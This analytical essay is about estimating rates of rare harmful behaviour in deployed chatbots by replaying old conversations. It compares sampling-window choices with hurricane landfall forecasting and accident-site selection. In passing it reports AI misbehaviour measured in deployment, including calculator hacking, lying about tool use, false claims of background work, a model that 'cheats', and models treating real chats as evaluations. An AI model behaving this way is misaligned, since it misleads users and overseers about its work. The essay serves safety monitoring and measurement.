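A developer can also try to correct the forecast for the new model by multiplying it by the ratio of the old model's observed rate to its simulated rate. For harassment, GPT-5.2 had a simulated rate of 37.6 and an observed rate of 56.0, so the correction would have raised the forecast for GPT-5.4 from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, it would have lowered the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the actual 11.4. The correction improves the forecast in about half of the nine categories for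 which Williams and colleagues publish the necessary figures. The replay's bias evidently changes from one model to the next, so measuring it on the old model is not enough to correct the forecast for the new one.

OpenAI has kept using deployment simulation. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the method supplied many of the observations behind the company's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, more often took actions its users had not intended.

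## Choosing which weeks of traffic to sample

A developer that replays old conversations has to decide how far back to sample. Williams and colleagues say that a window of several months covers more kinds of use and averages over seasonal changes, while the last few weeks are probably more like the traffic the new model will receive. They used long windows for their forecasts, but after looking at how rates had changed from week to week, they thought recent traffic might have been the better choice.

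Their four samples cover very unequal stretches of time.

| Model | Sampling window | Weeks | Conversations | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 14 | 200,000 | 14,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 4 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 7 | 200,000 | 27,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 2 | 700,000 | 330,000 |

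GPT-5's window ends the day before GPT-5.1's begins, and GPT-5.1's ends two days before GPT-5.2's begins, so release dates seem to have determined these lengths. The team checked its forecasts in the two-week window for GPT-5.4.

### Noise against drift

Each extra week in the window adds events, which reduces sampling noise, but it also makes the average conversation older. Suppose a developer grades n turns from each week. The true rate has been changing by a constant amount b per week and stands at r when the window ends. A window of L weeks yields about nLr events, so the variance of the estimated rate is r/(nL). The estimate describes the middle of the window, L/2 weeks before its end, when the rate differed from r by bL/2. Adding the variance to the square of this bias gives

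squared error = r/(nL) + (bL/2)²

The noise term falls as L grows and the drift term rises. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−r/(nL²) + b²L/2 = 0

L = cube root of 2r/(n b²)

If the rate r is 5 per 100,000, the sample n is 50,000 turns a week, and the drift b is 5% of r a week (0.25 per 100,000), then 2r/(n b²) equals 320 and the best window is about 6.8 weeks. That window contains 17 events. The sampling noise is 24% of the true rate and the bias is 17%, which combine to an error of 30%.

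If a behaviour is ten times rarer but has the same relative drift, r and b both fall by a factor of ten. The quantity under the cube root rises to 3,200, so the best window lengthens to 14.7 weeks. Rarer events need longer windows because their estimates are noisier.

| Rate per 100,000 | Events per week | Best window, weeks | Events in that window | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 1.7 | 262 | 8% |
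| 5 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 17 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 64% |

Getting the window length L slightly wrong does little harm. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, halving the best window raises the error from 30% to 35%, and doubling it raises the error to 38%. Using one window for every behaviour is a bigger compromise, because the best windows for the twenty behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4 would differ by a factor of about five if all twenty had the same relative drift.

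*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) reaches the same scaling without assuming a perfectly straight trend. It assumes only that the true mean changes by at most Δ from one period to the next. The best window is then proportional to Δ^(−2/3), just as L is proportional to b^(−2/3) in the formula above.

### When the total sample is fixed

In this derivation, a longer window brings more data, but OpenAI took about 200,000 conversations from each of the first three models, whether the window lasted four weeks or fourteen. Two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic later supplied 700,000, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have gone back months because it lacked recent conversations. With a fixed total of N conversations, the sampling variance is r/N for any window, so the shortest possible window is best under the simple model.

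A long window can still help if weeks differ for passing reasons, such as a news story or a school holiday. Suppose each week's rate scatters around the trend with standard deviation s, independently of the other weeks. The squared error is then

r/N + s²/L + (bL/2)²

and the best L is the cube root of 2s²/b². The rarity of the behaviour has dropped out. If weekly rates scatter by 15% and drift by 5% a week, the best window is 2.6 weeks, and if they scatter by 30%, it is 4.2 weeks. A window of seven or eight weeks would be right for a scatter of 15% if the drift were only 1% a week. For a developer with plenty of traffic, the case for long windows therefore rests on large weekly swings or slow drift, and both are things one can measure.

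Coverage is a separate consideration, and it matters more for finding new kinds of misbehaviour than for estimating the rates of known ones. If a model misbehaves only when people ask for help with tax returns, a sample from a month without such requests will not show it, however many conversations the developer replays. Economic forecasters have had the same problem. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that before the financial crisis, forecasters estimated their models on short windows that contained none of the earlier turbulence.

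### The gap before release

Conversations also age between the end of the sampling window and the period being forecast. Even the newest GPT-5.2 conversations were 6.7 weeks old by the middle of the period in which the team checked its forecasts for GPT-5.4.

With a gap of g weeks, the bias grows from bL/2 to b(L/2 + g), and the condition for the best window becomes

L³ + 2gL² = 2r/(n b²)

The extra term on the left is positive, so L has to be smaller than before. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, with 50,000 turns and 5% drift a week, a gap of 6.7 weeks shortens the best window from 6.8 weeks to 4.3. The window shrinks because squared bias grows faster the larger the bias already is, so each additional old week adds more error.

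Even so, the gap adds much more error than a poorly chosen window length. Under the same assumptions, a 4.3-week window gives an error of 54%, and one as long as GPT-5.2's gives 57%. If the developer sampled right up to the release, the gap would shrink to the two weeks between the release and the middle of the checking period, and the error would fall to 36%. But sampling late leaves the developer less time to replay and grade the conversations before deciding whether to release.

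If the drift is linear, the developer can remove the bias by fitting a line to the weekly rates and extending it to the release. But an estimate from a fitted line has four times the variance of the plain average at the end of the window, and the variance grows quickly beyond that point. With GPT-5.2's window and gap, it is about 25 times the variance of the plain average. For a behaviour with ten events in the sample, the relative standard error would rise from 32% to about 160%, so extending a trend is realistic only for the most common behaviours.

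### Where the straight line fails

A rate can't follow a linear trend for long. If a rate has been rising each week by 5% of its present value, it would have been zero twenty weeks ago. In the example with the 14.7-week window, it would have been about a quarter of its present level at the start of the window, so the formula already overstates the number of events because it uses r for every week.

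The rate may also rise in some weeks and fall in others. If each week's change is random in sign, with a standard deviation τ of 5% of r, old weeks distort the estimate much less than under steady drift. The squared difference between the window's average and the final rate then averages τ²L/3, and the best window is √(3r/(nτ²)) weeks. For a rate of 5 per 100,000, that is 22 weeks, compared with 6.8 for drift in one direction. To choose a window, the developer therefore needs to know both the typical size of a weekly change and whether the changes accumulate in one direction.

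Seasonal changes are a special case of reversal. GPT-5.2's window included Christmas and New Year, and the team checked its forecasts in March. If students use ChatGPT differently in term time, some weeks of the previous autumn could resemble March more than late December did, despite being older. Williams and colleagues also list sudden causes of change, including new tools and connectors, world events, and privacy changes that alter which conversations OpenAI may replay.

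Discarding all data from before a sudden change can make an estimate worse when events are very rare. Han and colleagues treat the case in which conditions have stayed the same for the last K periods and were different earlier. Someone who knew K would average just those periods. But suppose a rate doubled to 5 per 100,000 two weeks before the end of a seven-week window, again with 50,000 turns a week. The last two weeks contain five expected events and give an error of 45%. The full seven weeks give an estimate that is on average 36% too low, but the total error, including noise, is only about 41%. At 300 per 100,000, the same two weeks would contain 300 expected events and give an error of 6%, so there would be no reason to use older data.

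A compromise is to keep the old weeks but give them less weight. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* reports that Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich worked out the best weights for a single break between two regimes. The weights are constant within each regime and differ between them. In practice, forecasters do not know exactly when the break happened or how large it was.

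### Weights instead of a cut-off

A hard window counts a conversation from its first week fully and one from the day before not at all. Exponential weighting avoids this jump by letting the weight of a week shrink steadily with its age a, in proportion to e^(−a/τ), where τ now stands for a time constant in weeks. It is also easy to maintain. Each new estimate is a fixed share of the latest week's rate plus the remaining share of the previous estimate:

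new estimate = α × latest rate + (1 − α) × previous estimate

A large α makes the estimate follow recent weeks closely, and a small α makes it smoother.

With exponential weights of time constant τ, the average age of the data is τ, and the sampling noise is the same as for a hard window 2τ weeks long. The squared error is therefore r/(2nτ) + (bτ)², which is smallest when τ is half the best hard window length L. For the rate of 5 per 100,000, the best τ is 3.4 weeks, so a conversation's weight halves every 2.4 weeks. The error is then 30%, the same as with the best hard window.

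Kernel weighting is the general form. The analyst picks a function, called the kernel, for how weight declines with age, and a *bandwidth* h that stretches or compresses it. A hard window is a flat kernel with h = L. With a triangular kernel, the weight falls in a straight line from its maximum at the end of the window to zero at age h. The best h is then the cube root of 6r/(n b²), or 9.9 weeks in the example, and the error is 28.5%, compared with 29.6% for the best hard window. Bandwidth evidently matters far more than the shape of the kernel.

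Kernel smoothing works better in the middle of a record than at its end. In the middle, an analyst can average equally over earlier and later weeks, which cancels a linear drift. A forecaster at the end of the record has only earlier weeks, so the drift stays in the estimate. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, keeps constant weights over a recent window and mentions kernel smoothing as a possible extension that would need to handle this boundary problem.

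### Choosing the length from past errors

All these formulas need the drift, which nobody knows in advance. An analyst can instead try several window lengths on past data, forecasting many past weeks, each from the weeks before it, and keep the length with the smallest average error. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compares windows of 60 to 360 months in this way for American inflation, using almost 360 monthly forecasts from January 1988 to November 2017. Forecasts were much more accurate with a window of 120 months than with one of 60.

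A developer who counts rare events has far less evidence for choosing between windows. At 2.5 expected events a week, even someone who knew the true rate would typically miss next week's count by 63%, an average squared error of 0.40. Estimating the rate from a two-week window raises that error to 0.60, and a seven-week window raises it to 0.49. The squared errors for single weeks vary by more than this difference. It would take roughly 100 weekly forecasts to separate the two windows by two standard errors, but only 30 weeks passed between the launches of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

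Statisticians have proposed more refined methods. Han and colleagues compare the average over each window with the averages over all shorter ones. They count a difference as drift if it exceeds what noise could explain, and choose the window with the smallest sum of apparent drift and noise. They prove that its error is within a constant factor of the smallest achievable bound, apart from logarithmic terms. The guarantee costs a generous allowance for noise. For yes-or-no outcomes, part of the allowance is

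8 ln(2/δ′) / (3(B − 1))

where B is the number of turns and δ′ a small error probability. With seven weekly batches of 50,000 turns and an overall confidence of 90%, δ′ is about 0.005. The allowance for a single week is then at least 32 per 100,000. If the true rate is 5 per 100,000, no plausible drift would show up, and the method would simply choose the longest window. An analyst can set smaller constants, but the proof no longer applies.

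Djogbenou compares windows using the part of the forecast error that depends on the window. That part involves today's true coefficients, which the forecaster cannot observe, so the method estimates them by fitting a linear trend over a much longer pilot window and compares each candidate window with the result. This substantially reduced the squared forecast error in simulations. However, the method was designed for economic series with a measured value in every period. With a dozen harmful outputs in the pilot window, the fitted trend would be noisier than the averages it is used to evaluate.

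*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelets instead of an explicit window. Wavelets split a record into fluctuations of different durations so that an analyst can discard the small ones as noise. The analyst must still tell small but real fluctuations from noise, which is hard when events are rare. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose windows or weights. A developer could measure drift on common behaviours, where it is visible, and use the formula to scale the window for rare ones. This scaling is reliable only to the extent that rare and common behaviours drift alike.

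### Variation within a deployment

Williams and colleagues changed their minds about long windows after comparing how much each behaviour's rate varied from week to week while one model was in use with how much it changed from one model to the next. They excluded weeks with less than half the median number of sampled conversations. They also excluded GPT-5.4, because its two weeks covered too little of its deployment. For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between deployments, so the largest changes came with new models.

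Taken at face value, this means that rates can change as much within a few weeks as they do when OpenAI replaces the model. Old prefixes would then predict rates poorly, and recent ones would do better. The team warns that OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) and other settings while each model was in use. In its summary of the study, OpenAI recommends using the most recent data to reduce this kind of error but does not repeat the warning.

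The warning matters here because the weekly figures are rates for the model then in service, with that week's settings, while a replay generates every reply afresh with one new model and one set of instructions. If harassment rose in October because of a new system prompt, October's prefixes are not necessarily worse for a forecast than September's, though they may reflect the change because they include the old model's earlier replies. A cleaner test would replay prefixes from different weeks with the same model and settings and compare the rates.

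Sampling noise also makes weeks look different when the true rate is constant. If a behaviour has ten expected events in each of seven weeks, the highest weekly count will average 14.5 and the lowest 6.0 under a Poisson distribution, so the worst week will look about 2.4 times as bad as the best. Two seven-week deployments with the same constant rate would each have 70 expected events, and their observed rates would typically differ by a factor of only 1.1. Comparing the spread of weekly rates with the difference between deployments would therefore show more variation within deployments than between them, even if the true rate never changed.

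Ten events a week is high for these data. GPT-5.2's sample contained about 27,000 conversations a week, so ten events correspond to a rate of 37 per 100,000, and twelve of the twenty categories had lower rates. The median category had fewer than five expected events a week. Williams and colleagues plot error bars on the weekly rates, and excluding small weeks removes some of the worst noise, but they don't describe subtracting the remaining noise from the variation within deployments. Their result for the median category is therefore weak evidence that the traffic itself was changing.

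Comparing the variance of the weekly counts with their mean could have separated chance from real change. If each week has the same number of conversations, chance alone would make the two about equal, and any excess variance estimates the real weekly variation, the s² in the formula for a fixed total sample. The most common behaviours would be the most informative. At 250 per 100,000, GPT-5.2's sample holds about 67 events a week, and chance alone would make the highest of seven weekly counts about 1.4 times the lowest. A larger spread in those categories would be a good reason to distrust old weeks, but it would not show whether users, settings or repeated prompts from a few people had caused it.

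In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI warns of drift in the conversations and in its own processing and evaluation pipelines. Pipeline drift is another argument against long windows, because a change in how OpenAI strips personal details or stores tool results can alter a measured rate even if users and the model stay the same.

### The weeks after release

The period used to check a forecast is also a sample. Williams and colleagues decided in advance to use days 7 to 21 after the release of GPT-5.4. They do not explain the choice, but it leaves out the first week, when many users are probably testing the new model, comparing it with a rival or checking whether old jailbreaks still work. If such users supplied a fifth of that week's traffic and provoked harassment at three times the usual rate, the week's overall rate would be 40% above normal.

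Some of this testing surely continues into the second week. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for evaluations came from users informally trying out what the model could do. Two weeks also give each day of the week equal or nearly equal weight, which ten days would not.

An early check covers only the start of a model's working life. GPT-5's sampling window lasted fourteen weeks, and days 7 to 21 would have been a seventh of it. A forecast that holds in the third week may fail in the third month, after users have learned what the model will do and OpenAI has changed its instructions. The check also doesn't match the baselines. GPT-5's window opened on 7 August 2025, the date of its system card, so its rate includes the first week, which the check on GPT-5.4 leaves out. If new users distort the first week, only the GPT-5 rate is affected.

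### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

WildChat gives some idea of how bad an old baseline can be. It is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They compared the rates of harmful behaviour in these replies with those observed in real use.

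Forecasts from the old WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As a rough comparison, replays of recent traffic correctly predicted the direction of change between successive models in 20 of 27 cases of forbidden content (74%).

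These are respectable results for prompts more than two years old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with five OpenAI models, the old prompts even elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in its real deployment, although the people who wrote them had never encountered that behaviour. Behaviour that a model shows on ordinary requests will appear on old requests as well as new ones.

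The comparison also puts a rough limit on steady drift. A rate that grew by 5% a week for two years would end up 160 times as high. Even if age explained the whole average error of 2.44, the steady drift would be less than 1% a week. At 1% a week, the best window for a behaviour with 2.5 events a week would be 20 weeks instead of 6.8. So the 5% used in the earlier examples may be realistic over a month or two, but hardly over years. Comparing two distant periods cannot reveal swings that come and go in between, which is the kind of change Williams and colleagues thought they had seen within deployments.

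WildChat differs from current traffic in more than age. Its users volunteered to have their conversations published, which probably kept some sensitive subjects out. Sheahan and Carroll found that about 67% of their sample had at most two user turns and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Some of the extra error would remain even with conversations collected today, if they were equally short and public.

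The old prompts did worst on behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in six categories, including lying about tools, calculator hacking and false claims of background work, as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight categories of misalignment. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so if six of the eight averaged at least 37, the overall average could not be below 28. The two figures must come from different ways of averaging, and a few rates close to zero can produce very large ratios. Their other measure of error, based on the likelihood of the observed counts, was also significantly worse for the six categories, so it is credible that the errors there were larger, but not that they were 37 times as large.

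How old the sampled prompts can be therefore probably depends on the behaviour being measured. Insults and sexual requests have been part of chatbot traffic from the start, so a long window may work for them. Requests that depend on a browser, a code repository or a background task change whenever the product does, so even last quarter's conversations may be too old for them.

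## Hurricane landfalls: combining a long record with a short one

A forecaster who has an old record and a recent one can take a weighted average of the two, which can be more accurate than either alone. Jewson, Casey and Penzer (2005), in *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers*, worked out the best weights for hurricanes that strike the United States. Within months, the companies that model catastrophes for insurers had switched from the long record to a five-year outlook, which critics disputed for years. Twenty more hurricane seasons have since passed, so we can now check how well each baseline would have predicted them.

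The dispute followed a run of active years. An average of 1.64 hurricanes a year made landfall in the United States from 1900 to 1994, and 2.18 a year from 1995 to 2005. Forecasters had two physical explanations, a slow natural cycle in the Atlantic and climate change, and both implied that the higher rate would last. But the recent average was based on 24 hurricanes, compared with 156 for the older one. Starting the record earlier would have added doubtful data, because NOAA (2019), the US weather agency, considers records for southern Florida accurate only from about 1900.

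### The best mixture of two averages

Jewson and colleagues assume that annual counts follow a Poisson distribution. The rate was r₂ throughout the n₂ = 95 years to 1994 and has been r₁ in the n₁ = 11 years since, and 2006 will also have the rate r₁. The forecast gives a weight w to the recent average and 1 − w to the older one. Its expected squared error is

w² r₁/n₁ + (1 − w)² r₂/n₂ + (1 − w)² (r₁ − r₂)²

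The first two terms are the sampling noise in the two averages. The third is the squared bias that comes from using years with a different rate. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = [(r₁ − r₂)² + r₂/n₂] / [(r₁ − r₂)² + r₂/n₂ + r₁/n₁]

Each average's weight is thus inversely proportional to its squared error as an estimate of the current rate. The formula would work equally well for old and recent chatbot traffic, with turns in place of years.

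For hurricanes, w is 61% and the forecast is 1.97 landfalls a year. The typical error of this forecast is 0.35 a year, compared with 0.45 for the recent average alone and 0.50 for the average of all 106 years. Although the mixture is biased and the recent average is unbiased under these assumptions, the mixture has a smaller error because the older years remove more noise than they add bias.

The method assumes that the active period will certainly continue, and uses the older years only to reduce noise. In a later paper with the same main title, Binter, Jewson and colleagues therefore warn against reading the weight as the probability that the active period will continue. A forecaster who thinks the rate might fall back has to allow for that separately.

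### Intense hurricanes

Insurers care most about intense hurricanes, those in categories 3 to 5 on the five-point Saffir-Simpson scale of wind strength. Jewson, Penzer and Casey repeated the calculation for these hurricanes in a sequel, using slightly revised counts.

| Category | Landfalls 1900–1994 | Landfalls 1995–2005 | Rate per year, old and recent | Weight on recent years | Forecast for 2006 |
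|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 157 | 25 | 1.65, 2.27 | 66% | 2.06 |
| 2–5 | 94 | 17 | 0.99, 1.55 | 69% | 1.38 |
| 3–5 | 59 | 10 | 0.62, 0.91 | 52% | 0.77 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 1 | 0.17, 0.09 | 48% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.03, 0 | 100% | 0 |

The rows for all hurricanes and for categories 3 to 5 show how rarity changes the weight. For all hurricanes, the squared shift is (2.273 − 1.653)² = 0.385, the noise in the recent average is 2.273/11 = 0.207, and the noise in the older average is 1.653/95 = 0.017. So

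w = (0.385 + 0.017)/(0.385 + 0.017 + 0.207) = 0.66

For categories 3 to 5, the squared shift is 0.083, the recent noise is also 0.083, and the older noise is 0.0065:

w = (0.083 + 0.0065)/(0.083 + 0.0065 + 0.083) = 0.52

Intense hurricanes are about 40% as frequent as all hurricanes. The noise in the recent average is proportional to the rate, so it is 40% as large for intense hurricanes. The squared shift depends on the square of the rate and is 22% as large. As events become rarer, the bias from old data therefore shrinks faster than the noise in recent data, and the long record becomes more useful.

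The weight on the recent years depends on how much the landfall rate changed as well as on how rare the storms are. Landfalls in categories 3 to 5 rose by 46%, compared with 38% for all hurricanes. If they had also risen by 38%, the recent years would have received 44% of the weight. Storms in categories 2 to 5 are rarer than hurricanes as a whole, but the recent years get more weight for them because their rate rose by 56%.

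The formula fails for category 5. No category 5 hurricane made landfall from 1995 to 2005, so the estimated recent rate and its estimated noise are both zero, and the formula gives the recent rate all the weight. Jewson and colleagues reject the result and suggest a Bayesian method. At the older rate, there was about a 70% chance of no category 5 landfall in eleven years, so the absence of one is very weak evidence that the rate had changed. Adding half an event to each count, as the Jeffreys estimate does, lowers the recent years' weight to 10% and gives a forecast of one landfall in about 27 years.

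### How uncertain the weight is

The formula depends on the true rates, which nobody knows, so the forecaster substitutes the observed averages. The same few recent hurricanes then determine both the recent average and its weight. Jewson and colleagues acknowledge that their weight is only an estimate and could be rather different from the best value.

A single hurricane can visibly change the weight. The first paper, written before the 2005 season had ended, assumed four landfalls that year. The sequel counted five, plus one more in the older period than the first paper had, and the weight rose from 61% to 66%. The current list, NOAA's *North Atlantic Hurricane Basin (1851-2025)* (2026), has six landfalls for 2005 and 26 for the eleven years, which would raise the weight to 71%.

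The results for intense hurricanes are much more sensitive to chance. Chance could easily have produced 7 or 13 intense landfalls instead of 10. The weight on the recent years would have been 10% with 7 landfalls and 75% with 13, and the forecast would have ranged from 0.62 to 1.04 intense landfalls a year.

The short record also gets too much weight, because noise in the two averages makes the shift between them look larger. It inflates their squared difference by r₁/n₁ + r₂/n₂ on average. Subtracting that amount cuts the recent years' weight from 66% to 46% for all hurricanes. For intense hurricanes, the estimated shift falls to zero, because the squared difference of 0.083 is smaller than the 0.089 that noise alone would produce on average. The recent years' weight then falls to 7%.

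The landfall counts by themselves were therefore weak evidence of any change. Counts of all Atlantic hurricanes, including those that never reached land, were better evidence. These hurricanes averaged 8.45 a year from 1995 to 2005, compared with 5.28 over the whole record. Binter and colleagues calculate a weight of 94% on the recent years for these counts. It was reasonable to believe that the Atlantic had become more active, but much less certain that landfalls had increased in proportion.

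### Other ways to divide the record

Binter and colleagues did not believe that the rate had been constant from 1900 to 1994, so they divided the record into four periods. Landfalls averaged 1.77 a year up to 1942, 1.95 from 1943 to 1964, 1.27 from 1965 to 1994 and 2.27 from 1995. The best mixture gave 47% of the weight to the most recent period, 43% to 1943–1964, 9% to the earliest period and none to 1965–1994. The 1943–1964 data were more useful than the 1965–1994 data because conditions in 1943–1964 were more like the present. The estimated error fell from 0.37 to 0.31 landfalls a year, while the forecast rose only from 2.06 to 2.09.

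For categories 3 to 5, the recent average alone had a larger estimated error than the plain average since 1900 (0.29 compared with 0.27), even though the calculation assumed that the rate had risen. The four-period mixture reduced the error to 0.17. But a model with more weights to adjust will always look at least as good by this measure, and the team had no objective way to choose among the eight models it tried.

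In another paper of the series, Khare and Jewson assumed nothing about when the rate had changed and chose the window with the smallest errors in forecasting past years. The best window was between 6 and 33 years for all hurricanes and between 16 and 56 years for intense ones, depending on where they started the test. The longer windows for intense hurricanes agree with the formula that rarer events need longer records, but the ranges leave a forecaster with a very wide choice.

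### The medium-term rates of 2006

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers more than $80 billion. In 2006, the three main catastrophe modelling companies, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), AIR Worldwide and EQECAT, all introduced models with higher hurricane rates for the next five years. Jewson worked for RMS, although he and his co-authors state that the research on the two baselines was not part of his job there.

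RMS asked a panel of hurricane experts what landfall rates to expect. *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007) describes the resulting rates, which were 20% to 35% above the long-term average, with the larger increase for intense hurricanes. Applying these increases to the record since 1900 gives about 2.16 landfalls a year, slightly more than the mixture's 2.06.

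Small changes in the rate greatly altered expected losses. Clark (2009), who had developed the first hurricane catastrophe model and by then ran a consultancy, reports that the RMS and AIR models each raised estimates of average annual losses across the country by 40%, and EQECAT's raised them by 35% to 37%. Consumer groups objected that insurers had promised to base premiums on long-term data, according to Insurance Journal (2006). Florida's commission on hurricane models had not accepted any near-term model by 2009.

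RMS and AIR responded differently to the first quiet season, 2006, when no hurricane struck the United States. RMS kept its rates for the next five years, according to Insurance Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006). In 2007, AIR stopped forecasting sea temperatures five years ahead and instead offered a model of typical warm-ocean years, which reduced its estimated increase in losses from 40% to 16%.

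RMS's chief executive, Hemant Shah, later defended the forecasts by pointing out that they had stayed remarkably consistent while the experts changed. Pielke, who had served on the panel in 2008, found in *RMS Responds to the Sarasota Herald-Tribune* (2010) that the results were consistent because they depended mainly on RMS's procedure for combining the experts' answers and little on who gave them. If he is right, the agreement between successive panels did not independently support the rate.

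### Four landfalls in five years

Only four hurricanes struck the United States from 2006 to 2010, none above category 2. The Atlantic was fairly active, with 34 hurricanes, or 6.8 a year. All twelve of the hurricanes in 2010 missed the country. The experts had been roughly right that the Atlantic would stay active, but that activity did not lead to many US landfalls.

Clark's firm compared the forecasts with insured losses over the five years. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* reports that, by the firm's figures, AIR's model implied losses of $60.4 billion, EQECAT's $68.2 billion and RMS's $67.2 billion, while actual losses were $15.2 billion. However, the long-term average of about $10 billion a year would have implied $50 billion, which was also more than three times the actual losses.

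The modellers replied that a few quiet years do not prove a rate wrong. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) quotes RMS as saying that its figure was an average over many five-year periods, and David Smith of EQECAT as saying that even several years of data are little evidence about any model. One can test this by using the Poisson formula to calculate the chance of four or fewer landfalls in five years at each rate.

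| Baseline | Rate per year | Expected in five years | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 1900 | 1.72 | 8.6 | 7% |
| Mixture of old and recent averages | 2.06 | 10.3 | 2.4% |
| RMS, approximately | 2.16 | 10.8 | 1.7% |
| Average of 1995–2005 | 2.27 | 11.4 | 1.2% |

The quiet years count against the higher rates, but they were also unusual under the long-term rate. Four landfalls are 3.6 times as probable at 1.72 a year as at 2.16, which is only moderate evidence for the long record. The table overstates the evidence against the higher rates because it treats each rate as exactly known. Allowing for the mixture's estimated error of 0.37 a year raises its figure from 2.4% to about 4%. Annual counts also vary slightly more than they would under a Poisson distribution, which makes quiet spells a little more common.

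So the modellers were largely right about the statistics, but their defence also makes the forecast very hard to check. It takes about 40 years of landfalls, or eight consecutive five-year forecasts, to distinguish a rate of 2.16 a year from 1.72 by two standard errors. An insurer that paid for the higher rate in 2006 could not expect to learn from the outcome whether it had been justified.

Losses are even less informative than counts, because a few storms account for most of the total. Smith pointed out that annual losses averaged about $3 billion from 2006 to 2010 but $15 billion from 2004 to 2010, somewhat above the models' $12 to $13 billion. He was right that the starting year matters, but 2004 is a poor choice because the losses of 2004 and 2005 had prompted the new models, so they can't be used to test the models' forecasts.

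### Later forecasts

There were also four landfalls in the next five years. The probability of eight or fewer landfalls in a decade is about 1% at the long-term rate and less than 0.1% at RMS's 2006 rate. These figures somewhat exaggerate how unusual the decade was, because it ends just before landfalls picked up again.

In 2017, RMS's medium-term forecast fell below the long-term rate for the first time, by 1% for all hurricane landfalls in 2017–2021 and by 6% for those of major hurricanes (RMS 2017). RMS (2018) explained that its best-performing models had detected a shift to a quieter period, partly because fewer major hurricanes had formed in the Atlantic from 2012 to 2016. Fifteen hurricanes then struck from 2017 to 2021, when about 8.5 were expected and the chance of 15 or more was under 3%. The company had missed in the opposite direction in 2006, when it raised its rate just before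 a quiet decade. Two misses could be bad luck, but a forecast that follows recent years closely will make this kind of error whenever an active or quiet spell turns out to be temporary.

NOAA counts 32 landfalls over the twenty seasons from 2006 to 2025, or 1.6 a year, which is almost exactly the rate of 1900–1994. RMS's 2006 rate would have implied 43 over the same period. At that rate, the chance of 32 or fewer is about 5%, so the long record has given the better forecast, but the evidence is not conclusive.

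The modellers still disagreed in 2018, when AIR said that science did not support claims of better results from near-term forecasting. According to InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling*, RMS replied that every year it compared past landfalls with the forecasts its method would have made, to check that the method remained more skilful than the long-term average. This test uses far more data than checking a single forecast, but the record since 1900 contains only about 24 separate five-year periods, and the modellers already know what happened in them.

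RMS has since offered both rates to its clients. Moody's reports that the 2021–2025 forecast combined thirteen models and was offered alongside a long-term rate calculated from landfalls since 1900. More recent projections by Jewson (2024) add an estimated effect of climate change to an estimated baseline. In the early years of these projections, most of the uncertainty still comes from the baseline.

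## Accident blackspots and test prompts chosen from past failures

The catastrophe modelling companies raised their hurricane rates just after two exceptionally bad seasons. People act in response to bad years and bad places, but a high count is often partly due to bad luck. If someone picks a period or place because its count was high, the next count will on average be lower, even if nobody does anything. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

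Suppose a county has 1,000 road junctions, each with a true rate of one accident a year. Over three years the average junction has three accidents, but about 34 junctions have seven or more by chance. The county's engineers pick the 20 junctions with the highest counts, which have had about 157 accidents in total, or 7.9 each. In the next three years these junctions will have about 60, because their true rate is the same as every other junction's. This 62% fall is then wrongly credited to whatever the engineers installed there.

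Selecting the junctions with the most accidents biases the estimates upward, because it favours counts that were high by chance. Pooling the results of 200 such counties would not remove this bias, but a longer baseline reduces it. With ten years of data, the worst 20 junctions average 18.4 accidents each instead of the expected 10, and their counts later fall by 46%. Real junctions differ in danger, so part of a high count persists, and the analyst has to estimate how much.

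### Speed cameras in Britain

Britain began a programme of speed and red-light cameras in eight pilot areas in 2000 and then extended it. To qualify for a camera, a site needed a minimum number of recent collisions and casualties. The government later compared each camera's results with a baseline period, usually three years, which often overlapped with the years that had qualified the site.

Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues (2005), in *The national safety camera programme*, evaluated 38 areas up to March 2004. After allowing for the national trend, they found 22% fewer injury collisions at camera sites and 42% fewer people killed or seriously injured (1,745 fewer a year). They stated that these figures did not account for how the sites had been chosen.

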